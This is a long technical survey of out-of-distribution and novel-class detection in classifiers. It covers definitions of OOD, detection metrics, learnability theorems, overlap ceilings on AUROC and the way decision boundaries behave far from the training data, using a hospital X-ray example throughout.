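# When unseen classes can be detected as out-of-distribution: class separation, cluster geometry and the limits of decision boundaries

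## What it means for an unseen class to be out-of-distribution

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. It also assigns one of these classes to inputs that belong to none of them, because it has no other output. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging such inputs so that a person or another system can deal with them. Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same probability distribution as the labelled training examples, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. A novel class is one that is missing from the training labels and whose examples appear after training.

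*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that is short of doctors. A neural network diagnoses known diseases from X-rays as they arrive. At the end of each week, a second system searches that week's images for a disease the network wasn't trained on, such as pneumonia caused by a new virus. The new X-rays are also frontal chest images and differ from those of known conditions only in small details, so the network may well diagnose a known condition with high confidence. If the second system detects the new X-rays, experts label them over the following week, and the hospital updates both systems. Whether these X-rays are "out-of-distribution" depends on how the term is defined.

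### Three senses of the term

In the most literal sense, an input is OOD when its probability density p(x) under the training distribution falls below some small number α. Țifrea and colleagues treat the members of a novel class as a subset of these low-density points. A stricter definition requires an OOD input to lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the region of input space where that distribution can produce points. Most of the field has settled on a definition based on labels. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that for most machine-learning tasks "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels, which makes data OOD when their labels do not overlap with the training labels.

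A novel class has a different label by definition. Whether it also has low density or different support depends on the data, and the answers to these two questions can differ.

Suppose that inputs are single numbers, as in an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the novel class follows one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. At 2, the mean of the novel class, the density of known inputs is about a seventh of its peak, so a suitable cutoff will mark a typical novel input as low-density. But both densities are positive everywhere on the number line, so the two distributions have the same support and no input is certain to be novel.

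A model can also assign higher density to images from outside its training distribution than to images from within it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative network that computes an image's density, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. They then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For practical purposes, the two collections have disjoint supports, yet the model gave the house numbers higher density. They averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, against 3.464 for CIFAR-10 images held back from training, and fewer bits mean higher density. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The true density of CIFAR-10 at a house number is presumably close to zero, but a detector can use only the density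 its model has learned.

A class can also be new without having low density or different support. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points to benchmarks that can treat one of "African elephant" and "African bush elephant" as known and the other as novel. Pictures of the two classes lie among each other.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. They consider distributions over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, and call a distribution OOD if nearly all of its probability mass lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. A car labelled "car" is therefore OOD for a training set of labelled animals. Because the label is part of the pair, every novel class meets this definition automatically, including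 the bush elephant. But a detector receives only x, so the definition specifies which inputs it should flag without establishing whether anything in those inputs makes that possible.

Density has a further weakness as a criterion, which Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, demonstrate with a change of variables. Re-encode every input with an invertible function f, which loses no information, and the density at each point changes by the factor by which f stretches space there:

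p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Under weak assumptions, one can choose the re-encoding f so that every point has the same density. No density cutoff can then separate OOD inputs from the rest, however good the model of the data. Re-encoding does not change the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x). Li and colleagues argue that detection requires this ratio, because by Bayes' rule it ranks inputs by their probability of being OOD, and that p(x) alone does not determine it.

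### Corrupted images and isolated anomalies

In covariate shift, the inputs look different but their labels stay valid. For example, an X-ray from a new machine may look different from every training image and still show a known disease. Semantic shift is the arrival of new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. A vision system that sees its first bicycle faces semantic shift, while one that sees familiar objects at night faces covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues also separate the two when scoring detectors. A detector that flags a blurry dog has made a mistake, because the image still shows a dog.

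That convention suits most classifiers. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, users may want a model to reject any input that differs from its training data, including images from a new machine. Detectors don't always conform to the convention either. When Long and colleagues tested them on generated images in a range of styles, strong style shifts, such as papercut, made many detectors more likely to treat an image as OOD.

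Anomalies also differ from novel classes in that they need not come from a different distribution. An image of a known pneumonia in a patient whose heart lies on the right side of the chest is rare and far from most of the training data, but it comes from the same distribution. As Li and colleagues note, a point in a sparse region of the training distribution need not indicate any shift. Anomalies also usually occur singly, whereas a new contagious disease puts several patients into the same week's batch. Because their images resemble one another, a detector can look for them as a group, even when each image alone would pass for a known disease.

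### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a single number for each input, the detection score, and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. The simplest score is based on the highest probability the classifier assigns to any known class: the lower that probability, the higher the score. Other scores measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation, or how much several networks disagree about it, as in ERD (Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement), the method of Țifrea and colleagues. Lowering the threshold catches more novel inputs but also causes more false alarms.

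Two performance measures recur throughout the literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random known one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance. TNR@95, the true negative rate at 95% detection, is the share of known inputs left unflagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of novel inputs. Some papers reverse this convention. Li and colleagues, for example, set the threshold so that 95% of known inputs pass, then count the novel inputs that also pass.

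A simple case connects these measures to the idea of separation. Let the scores of known and novel inputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and let their means lie d standard deviations apart. Draw one score from each. The difference between them is itself normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2 (in units of the common spread), so the chance that the novel score is the larger is

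AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The threshold that catches 95% of novel inputs sits 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, which gives TNR@95 = Φ(d − 1.645).

| Separation d | AUROC | TNR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 that catches 95% of novel inputs still flags 36% of known ones. Neither the AUROC nor this false-positive rate depends on how rare novel inputs are, but the share of alarms that are false does.

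Real scores only roughly follow a normal distribution. *RankOOD* (2025) reports results for the largest-probability score on novel classes that resemble the known ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the AUROC is 0.88. The formulas then predict a TNR@95 of 0.51, close to the 0.52 calculated from the reported error rate. With CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the AUROC is 0.80. The formulas predict a TNR@95 of 0.33, but the reported error rate gives 0.45.

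The same arithmetic shows that the density of the known class is not always the best score for detecting novel inputs. When the known inputs centre on 0 and the novel ones on 2, ranking inputs by x gives an AUROC of 0.92. Ranking them by the exact density of the known class gives only 0.86, because this also flags known inputs far to the left of 0, where the novel class hardly ever appears. Li and colleagues point out that moving the mean of a normal curve fitted to the known data further and further left improves detection, even though it makes the curve fit those data worse.

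### Near, far and how to measure the distance

Novel classes that share most features with the training data are near OOD, and those that share few are far OOD. The new pneumonia is near OOD, while a holiday photograph put in the hospital's files by mistake is far OOD. Benchmarks define the two groups in different ways. The first version of *OpenOOD* (2022) used "near" only for data with new classes and no other change, and "far" for data with an obvious change of style. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues grouped data sets by content, with other photographs of objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. For the thousand categories of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they could not sort by meaning, so they grouped data sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Grouping by difficulty makes near OOD harder by construction. Benchmark work still uses these groups,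 as in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026).

Long and colleagues reject a sharp line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution, comparing the problem to asking how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They used the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to measure how far each test image was in meaning from its nearest ImageNet training image. They then sorted the test images into eight levels by this distance. Most detectors' AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the lowest level to the highest.

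CLIP features are one ruler among several. One can measure distance in input space, pixel by pixel. One can measure it in the classifier's feature space, the space of its internal representations, usually those of the last hidden layer. Or one can ask how hard a given kind of model finds it to tell the two groups apart. The *H*-divergence, which *Multimodal Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) takes from earlier work by Ben-David and others, makes the last idea exact. For a family H of yes-or-no classifiers η and two distributions S and T,

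d_H(S, T) = 2 · sup over η in H of | Pr_S[η(x) = 1] − Pr_T[η(x) = 1] |.

The value runs from 0, when no member of the family does better than guessing, to 2, when one of them separates the groups completely. In practice, one can train a classifier on part of the two samples and check its accuracy on the rest, as *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes.

How separate novel inputs are from known ones depends on the measure, even in tiny examples. Suppose the known inputs are at two opposite corners of a square, (0,0) and (1,1), and the novel inputs are at the other two. In input space, every novel point is one side length away from every known point. But a straight line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, so for linear classifiers the divergence is 1 and the best accuracy is 75%. A small network with a hidden layer can separate the two groups perfectly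 with a bent boundary.

A difference that is obvious in the input can be missing from feature space. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II* gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that tells jungle, desert and snow apart by average colour alone, and so cannot distinguish a picture of a white house from snow. Li and colleagues showed the same effect in a real network by training an 18-layer image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then testing it on dogs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require the features that tell cats from dogs, and the two animals overlapped heavily in feature space. A score based on distance from the training features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

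Even when the features distinguish an unseen class from the known ones, irrelevant variation may obscure the difference in a distance computed over all feature directions. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of a distance score in ImageNet classifiers by more than ten points on average by keeping only the directions that best separated the novel data, but they needed the novel data to find those directions.

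### What a detector has to work with

How much of this a detector can overcome depends on the data it has. In the simplest setting, it has only labelled examples of known classes. The labels help. In one comparison from *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024), with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the novel ones, a nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 0.91 on features learned with labels and 0.82 on features learned without them.

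The hospital also has each week's unlabelled batch, which mixes known and novel diseases in unknown proportion. Țifrea and colleagues call this setting semi-supervised novelty detection. The batch costs nothing to collect and contains images of the class that the detector must find, but the detector has to wait for the batch to arrive.

A third possibility is a set of known outliers, examples that someone has already identified as belonging to no known class. These help to the extent that they resemble the outliers that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "other" class. It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. In a separate test, training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain on outliers improved detection on most of the novel-class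 benchmarks, but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.

Large pretrained networks also bring in outside knowledge. Țifrea and colleagues found that these networks detected novel classes well when the known and novel classes resembled the pretraining photographs, but poorly when the novel classes were unknown diseases in X-rays. They also object to tuning a method's settings on examples of the novel class used to test it, because this turns the problem into supervised detection of a class that is already known.

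## How far apart the classes must be: learning from known classes alone

A detector trained only on known classes must learn where those classes end. The hospital has thousands of X-rays of known diseases and none of the new pneumonia, so its training images can't show whether the detector would mistake unfamiliar X-rays for known diseases. Learning theory studies under what conditions a detector can still reach a low error rate, and how many training examples this takes.

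### The learning problem

Training inputs come from a known distribution D_in. After training, each input comes from D_in with probability 1 − α and from a novel distribution D_out with probability α. A learner is any procedure that turns the training inputs into a rule for accepting or flagging later ones. The risk of a rule is its overall error rate:

risk = (1 − α) × (share of known inputs flagged) + α × (share of novel inputs accepted)

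The learner never receives an example from D_out, but it knows which pairs of D_in and D_out are possible. For example, it may know that novel inputs always lie at least a certain distance from known ones. An input is "out-of-distribution" here if it comes from D_out. Whether it also lies outside the support of D_in depends on each theorem's assumptions.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two standards from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. Detection is uniformly learnable if, for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a single number of training examples that, for every possible pair, brings the risk within ε of the best achievable with probability at least 1 − δ. Detection is non-uniformly learnable if that number may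 depend on the pair, in which case the learner must use the data to determine when to stop. The hospital could calculate how many X-rays it needs before collecting any under the uniform standard, but would find out only when the procedure stopped under the non-uniform one.

### When known and novel inputs overlap

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that overlap between known and novel inputs generally makes detection unlearnable. Take again the normal distributions centred on 0 for known inputs and on 2 for novel ones. To minimise risk, a rule should flag every input above

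1 + ½ ln((1 − α)/α).

This cutoff is 1 when half of all inputs are novel, 2.1 when a tenth are, and 3.3 when a hundredth are. But the training data look the same in all three cases, so a learner that does not know α cannot tell which cutoff to use, however many examples it has.

The general proof follows the same idea. Since α leaves no trace in the training data, one rule has to come close to the best risk for every α at once. It must therefore have nearly the lowest false-alarm rate that any rule can have and nearly the lowest miss rate. Writing R_in for the share of known inputs flagged and R_out for the share of novel inputs accepted, this requires

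min [(1 − α) R_in + α R_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out,

where each minimum runs over all available rules. Accepting everything brings R_in to zero and flagging everything brings R_out to zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is positive, because every rule makes some errors where the distributions overlap. The two sides cannot be equal, and learning fails.

This theorem requires the learner to match the best rule for each α, which is a high standard. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the learner knows α.

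The problem remains with AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on α, because the learner also does not know where the novel class is. Ranking inputs by x gives an AUROC of 0.92 when the novel inputs centre on 2, but only 0.08 when they centre on −2, in which case the learner should have used −x. Ranking by distance from 0 gives 0.86 in both cases, and no score has a higher average over the two. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that when possible novel classes overlap with different parts of the known data, no learner can approach the best AUROC for all of them.

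They also found conditions under which detection succeeds. If the input space is bounded and D_in is one of finitely many candidates, as when a developer works with a fixed collection of datasets, enough training inputs will identify the true candidate. Detection is then learnable exactly when each candidate has a single rule that comes close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate for every possible novel distribution. The classes at 2 and −2 violate this demanding condition.

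Another favourable case is when known and novel inputs together fill the input space fairly evenly, meaning that the density of an equal mixture of the two, relative to a fixed finite measure, stays between 1/b and b for some constant b. Novel inputs must then be present wherever known inputs are absent, and no small region can contain many of them. If a family of rules of limited complexity includes an error-free rule for every such pair of known and novel distributions, a learner can find a rule whose excess risk shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n with n examples. The hospital has no reason to expect a new disease to meet this condition, since the disease may occupy only a small part of the space that known diseases leave free.

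### The ceiling that overlap puts on any detector

Even a detector that knew both distributions exactly could not separate inputs that either might have produced. The total variation distance V measures how much room this leaves. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of inputs, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. For discrete inputs, as *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) sets out, it equals

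V = 1 − Σ min(D_in(x), D_out(x)),

so 1 − V is the probability mass that the two distributions share.

The inputs that a detector flags at a given threshold form one such set. The share of novel inputs it catches can therefore exceed the share of known inputs it flags by at most V, and of course cannot exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second, which gives

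AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(x + V, 1) dx = ½ + V − V²/2.

V also limits TNR@95, by the same reasoning. To detect 95% of novel inputs, a detector must flag at least a fraction 0.95 − V of known inputs, so TNR@95 is at most V + 0.05.

| V | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TNR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

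*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the AUROC formula as the performance of the best possible detector for telling machine-written text from human text. The formula is actually a ceiling, which the best detector reaches for some pairs of distributions but not others. If known inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and novel ones are uniform between V and 1 + V, the best detector reaches this ceiling. For the normal distributions centred on 0 and 2, V is 0.68 and the ceiling is 0.95, but the best detector gets only 0.92. An earlier bound by Shapiro, cited in *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021), has the same form but uses a different measure of overlap.

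By the same formula, an AUROC of a implies that V is at least 1 − √(2(1 − a)), apart from sampling error. The AUROC of 0.88 in *RankOOD*, for classes that resemble those of CIFAR-10, therefore means that V is at least about 0.5. A low AUROC does not imply that V is small, because the score may be a poor one. A better choice of features cannot raise the maximum AUROC that the original inputs allow, but poor features can lower it, as with the cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' network.

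### Why disjoint supports are not enough

When the supports do not overlap, V is 1 and a perfect rule exists. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner given only known inputs can come close to that rule for every such pair, even under the non-uniform standard.

Suppose that known inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and that a learner trains on M examples. In a second case, a gap of width w is removed from the interval, and the entire novel class sits at a single point inside it. The chance that any of M examples from the full interval falls where the gap would be is at most Mw, which can be made as small as we like by shrinking w. The learner will therefore almost always produce the same rule with or without the gap. If that rule accepts the point in the gap, it misses every novel input. Since the gap could be anywhere, the learner can avoid this only by rarely accepting any given point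 in the interval, but then it flags most known inputs when there is no gap. Balancing the two errors shows that every learner has an expected risk of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of known and novel distributions, where α is the fraction of inputs that are novel. When a tenth of inputs are novel, this minimum is 0.09, compared with a risk of 0.10 for a rule that accepts everything.

In ordinary classification, restricting the learner to simple rules would solve such problems. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Rules that flag everything above some cutoff on a line have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single point either way but cannot flag the lower of two points and accept the higher. A family of yes-or-no rules is learnable from labelled examples of both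 kinds exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

Fang and colleagues showed that a finite VC dimension is not enough for detection with disjoint supports if the family can flag any given point and its rules can accept unlimited numbers of points. They conjectured that it would be enough if, for every pair, some rule also came close to minimising both kinds of error. The example with the gap refutes this, and it needs only rules that accept the whole interval except for one point. No such rule flags two points in the interval, so the family has VC dimension 1. It also includes a rule with zero risk for every pair. But each training input eliminates at most the one rule that flags it, so infinitely many rules remain after any finite number of examples, and the learner has no novel inputs to help it choose among them.

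Fixed neural networks with common activation functions also have finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable across all disjoint pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this helps little because the number of possible images is so large. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10^7,398 different images. With one known class, the learner would also need a family of classifiers that covers nearly every possible way to divide these images into accepted and flagged.

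### Related results on learning from positive examples

The same difficulty appears in positive-only learning, where the learner must find the boundary of a region from examples inside it. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, note that even half-planes cannot be learned this way in the worst case. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) considers a learner that can also ask whether points it chooses belong to the region. These queries do not help on an infinite domain if the region might be the whole domain or all of it except one point, as in the example with the gap.

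Lee and colleagues show that every family of finite VC dimension becomes learnable when the learner also has samples from a reference distribution that covers both sides of the boundary. This distribution can differ from the true distribution of later inputs, as long as no region that is common among later inputs is very rare in the reference sample. It could, for example, be half true data and half irrelevant material. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension and, for a mixture like this, to 1/ε². The hospital's weekly batch could play a similar role if it already contained the new disease, but a detector trained on known classes alone has no such sample.

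Without a reference sample, the learner can only be cautious about which points it accepts. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, recall that if a family of regions is learnable from positive examples, one simple method learns it. The method accepts only the points that lie in every region compatible with the training data. These points usually form a region outside the family. The paper's new theorem is about learners that must choose a region from the family without using randomness. For some families on very large infinite domains, whether such a learner exists cannot be decided from the standard axioms of mathematics. For countable domains, which include all digital images, the paper gives an exact criterion for when one exists.

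### What a gap makes possible

The learner that Garov and Chaudhuri propose uses the same kind of caution. It accepts an input only if no pair compatible with the training data could produce that input as a novel one. How much it can accept depends on the assumptions about the pairs:

| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the pair | Learnable with one sample size for all pairs |
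|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | Only with a bound on the size of the known support |
| Disjoint supports, and either density is smooth | Yes | Only with a bound on the size of the known support |
| Disjoint supports, and the known support is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with such a bound |

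If every novel input lies more than τ from the known support, a learner given τ can accept only the inputs within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts a novel input, and it raises false alarms only in parts of the known support where the training data are too sparse.

We can bound how many examples this takes by dividing the support into M cells, each with a diameter of at most τ. One training example in a cell makes the rule accept the whole cell. With N examples, a cell of probability p remains empty with probability (1 − p)^N, so it contributes at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected false-alarm rate. This product is at most 1/(eN) for any p, so the expected false-alarm rate over all M cells is at most M/(eN).

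As a worked example, with numbers that do not come from Garov and Chaudhuri, suppose the known inputs lie in a unit square and τ is 0.1. The cells of a 15 by 15 grid have diagonals of 0.094, which is below τ, so M is 225. With 10,000 training examples, the rule flags at most about 0.8% of known inputs on average, however they are distributed within the square. A guarantee that holds with high probability takes more examples. By Garov and Chaudhuri's argument, it takes about (M/ε) ln(M/δ), or 225,000 to be 99% sure of flagging no more than 1% of known inputs.

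In a ten-dimensional unit cube, the cells' sides can be at most 0.1/√10 long, so there are 32 cells along each edge and about 10^15 in total. Keeping the same bound of 0.8% would take about 5 × 10^16 examples. This increase is partly because a gap of 0.1 is smaller relative to a ten-dimensional cube than to a square. But even if τ grows in proportion to the diagonal, there are still 15 cells along each edge and almost 6 × 10^11 in total.

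However, the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the known support, not of the space around it. If the known inputs lie on a flat unit square inside the ten-dimensional space, 225 cells still cover them, and 10,000 examples still suffice. An X-ray may have a million pixels, but the hospital might have enough known X-rays if they vary in only a few independent ways. It will not have enough if they vary in dozens of ways and the gap is small. This is also a reason to measure distance in a feature space with few important directions, if the features preserve the gap.

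Learning also requires knowing τ. If the assumed gap is too large, the learner may accept novel inputs. If it is too small, the learner stays safe but needs more data, because halving τ roughly quadruples the number of cells in two dimensions and multiplies it by about a thousand in ten dimensions.

Fang and colleagues showed earlier that a nearest-neighbour detector works when a gap separates known from novel classes and the whole input space is closed and bounded. Garov and Chaudhuri only require the known support to have a bounded diameter. Without any bound, no fixed number of examples suffices, because the known support could consist of any number of isolated points. For example, if there are 2N known points and N novel ones, each 2τ from the next, then after N examples at least N known points remain unseen, and a detector cannot distinguish them from the novel ones. The risk on some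 pair is then at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2.

The non-uniform learner avoids this by first estimating the size of the support. It takes one training example as a centre, draws (2/ε) ln(2/δ) more and measures the distance to the farthest one. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, a ball of that radius around the centre contains all but ε/2 of the known probability mass. For ε = δ = 0.01, this step needs about 1,060 examples. The learner then runs the bounded method inside the ball, and the number of further examples depends on the ball's size.

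### Smooth densities and convex supports

A near novel class may leave no gap of known size. Fang and colleagues called the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri offer a partial answer for supports that are disjoint but may come arbitrarily close. Their condition is that the density f of either the known or the novel inputs does not change too abruptly:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C |x − y|^γ,

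with constants C and γ that the learner knows. Mathematicians call such functions Hölder continuous.

If the novel density is smooth, it must be zero throughout the known support and can rise only gradually outside it. This rules out a novel class concentrated at a single point in a tiny gap. On a line with γ = 1 and C = 100, a gap of width w in the known support can contain at most 25w² of the novel probability mass, so a gap of width 0.02 can contain at most 1%. The learner can therefore accept small cells around the training examples, because these cells contain few novel inputs.

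If the known density is smooth instead, it must fade out towards the novel support. The learner can then count the training examples in each small cell and accept only inputs that fall in cells with enough of them. This wrongly rejects few known inputs, because few lie near the edge. Both methods divide the space into cells, so in high dimensions they need at least as many examples as the gap method.

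A convex support contains the line segment between any two of its points. The learner can therefore safely accept the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region containing them. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the smallest example to the largest. If the N training examples and a new known input come from the same continuous distribution, the new input is equally likely to have any of the N + 1 ranks. It therefore falls outside the interval with probability 2/(N + 1), which is 1% for 199 examples.

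In two dimensions the method can fail completely. Suppose nearly all known inputs lie on the edge of a disc. The hull of any finite number of them is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so almost every new known input falls outside it. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no other learner can handle all such cases either. If the known inputs have a density, they can't lie exactly on the edge, and with enough examples the hull contains almost all of them. But they can still concentrate in an arbitrarily thin ring along the edge, and the learner needs more examples as the ring gets thinner, so no single sample size works for all convex supports.

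### Worst cases and natural data

Most of these impossibility results are about the worst pair in a large set. Each learner fails on some pair, but different learners may fail on different pairs. *GradPCA* (2025) shows, for example, that for any detector and any known distribution, some novel distribution makes the detector no better than guessing. One can construct such a distribution simply by placing the novel inputs where the detector accepts them. The theorem is no evidence that new diseases or new kinds of animal arise in this way.

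Detectors often do well on familiar image data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several detectors with CIFAR-10 as the known data and found high AUROCs across various types of OOD input. Handwritten digits and pictures of butterflies received scores far from those of known images, while flipped and adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images scored closer to them. These results are consistent with the theorems, since digits differ widely from photographs of objects, but they are weak evidence about classes that resemble the known ones. Garov and Chaudhuri concede that their positive results do not explain why detectors succeed in practice across so many benchmarks. They suggest studying average risk over plausible pairs instead of the worst case, and giving the detector a batch of unlabelled inputs at once.

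A positive theorem applies only where its assumption holds. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) assumes that the mean scores of known and novel inputs are at least Δ apart. If the scores of known inputs have standard deviation σ, a threshold halfway between the means wrongly flags at most a fraction 4σ²/Δ² of known inputs as novel, which is 4% when Δ = 10σ. But the hospital cannot check from its existing X-rays whether the mean score for the next disease will be that far from the mean for known ones. Nor can it check the assumptions about τ and the smoothness of the novel density. Data from earlier novel classes can make such assumptions more plausible, but the next class may differ from all of them.

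Detection can also succeed without a guarantee. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses a test that detects shifts in batches of data given to pretrained models for tabular data. For shifts close to the training data, the lower bound on the test's detection rate can be vacuous even when the test detects the shift in practice. Only the total variation ceiling applies to each pair individually. If two kinds of X-ray produce nearly the same distribution of images, no detector can reliably separate them one image at a time.

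Most of the learners in these theorems also ignore the training data's class labels. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that this may discard useful information, because in some problems the way known inputs divide into classes helps show where novel inputs can lie.

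## What boundaries between known classes can reveal about an unseen one

Unlike the learners in these theorems, a network trained on class labels has decision boundaries, the surfaces on which its predicted class changes. Many detectors treat an input near a boundary as more likely to be OOD, because the classifier's prediction there is uncertain. But training only requires the boundaries to separate the known classes from one another, not to enclose any of them, so an input can be far from every boundary and every training example. In this section, an input is OOD if its true label is not among the known ones, whatever its density.

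### An example with two known classes

Suppose that inputs are points in a plane. Two equally common known classes follow round normal distributions with variance 2 in each direction, centred on (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The log-odds of the right-hand class (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the other class) are

(‖x − (−2, 0)‖² − ‖x − (2, 0)‖²) / 4 = 2x₁.

The second coordinate cancels out. The boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, and the right-hand class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x₁)), which is 0.982 at the centre of that class. The table shows what happens when a novel class with the same spread appears in different places.

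| Centre of novel class | Highest class probability there | Distance to boundary | Distance to nearest known centre | AUROC by class probability | AUROC by distance to nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 0.5 | 0 | 6.3 | 0.73 | above 0.99 |
| (2, 6) | 0.982 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | above 0.99 |
| (6, 0) | over 0.9999 | 6 | 4 | 0.02 | above 0.93 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.73 | about 0.5 |

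A detector that flags low class probabilities catches the point (0, 6) but misses (2, 6), where the classifier is exactly as confident as at a known centre. At (6, 0) the classifier is even more confident, although the point is almost three standard deviations from the nearest centre. For an unseen class centred there, ranking inputs by class probability is far worse than guessing. Even the class at (0, 6) gives an AUROC of only 0.73, because its members spread to both sides of the boundary and some known inputs also lie near it.

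Distance to the nearest known centre works much better for these three classes, but it fails for a class midway between the known ones. For a novel class at (0, 0), the ratio of novel to known density depends only on an input's distance from the boundary. Class probability therefore gives the best possible ranking, and no detector can exceed its AUROC of 0.73.

### Confidence far from the training data

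The high confidence at (6, 0) is typical of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, t) for an input t. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input x, such a network's confidence in some class at αx approaches 1 as α grows.

The proof uses the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. Once we fix which units are on, the class scores are f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row for each class. There are finitely many on-off patterns, and they divide the input space into finitely many convex regions. A ray from the origin eventually enters one of these regions and stays there. From then on, the score of class k at the point αx is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is its row of V. The gap between the class with the largest slope v_k · x and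 every other class grows linearly with α, so the probability of that class tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix V has two identical rows, because the classes for those rows could remain tied. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. In the example, the class probability is only 0.55 at (0.1, 6) but 0.9999 at (4.6, 276), which is 46 times farther from the origin. Only points on the vertical axis stay at 0.5.

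Pixel values have a fixed range, so one can't scale an image up indefinitely, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that pictures of two-dimensional examples are misleading for this reason, and also because deep networks respond mainly to features that distinguish the known classes. An unrelated image usually has few of these features, or has them in unusual combinations. Its internal representation z is then shorter, or less aligned with any class's weight vector w_k. Since the class score is

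w_k · z = ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k,

where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors, both effects tend to lower the network's confidence, provided that the weight vectors are well spread out. In one experiment, Pearce and colleagues fixed these vectors in various arrangements and trained the rest of a network on three kinds of handwritten digit. Every arrangement gave an accuracy of about 99.5%, but pictures of clothing were easy to detect only when the vectors were evenly spaced or the network had learned them itself. Boundaries that classify known inputs equally well can therefore differ greatly in how well they reveal unknown ones.

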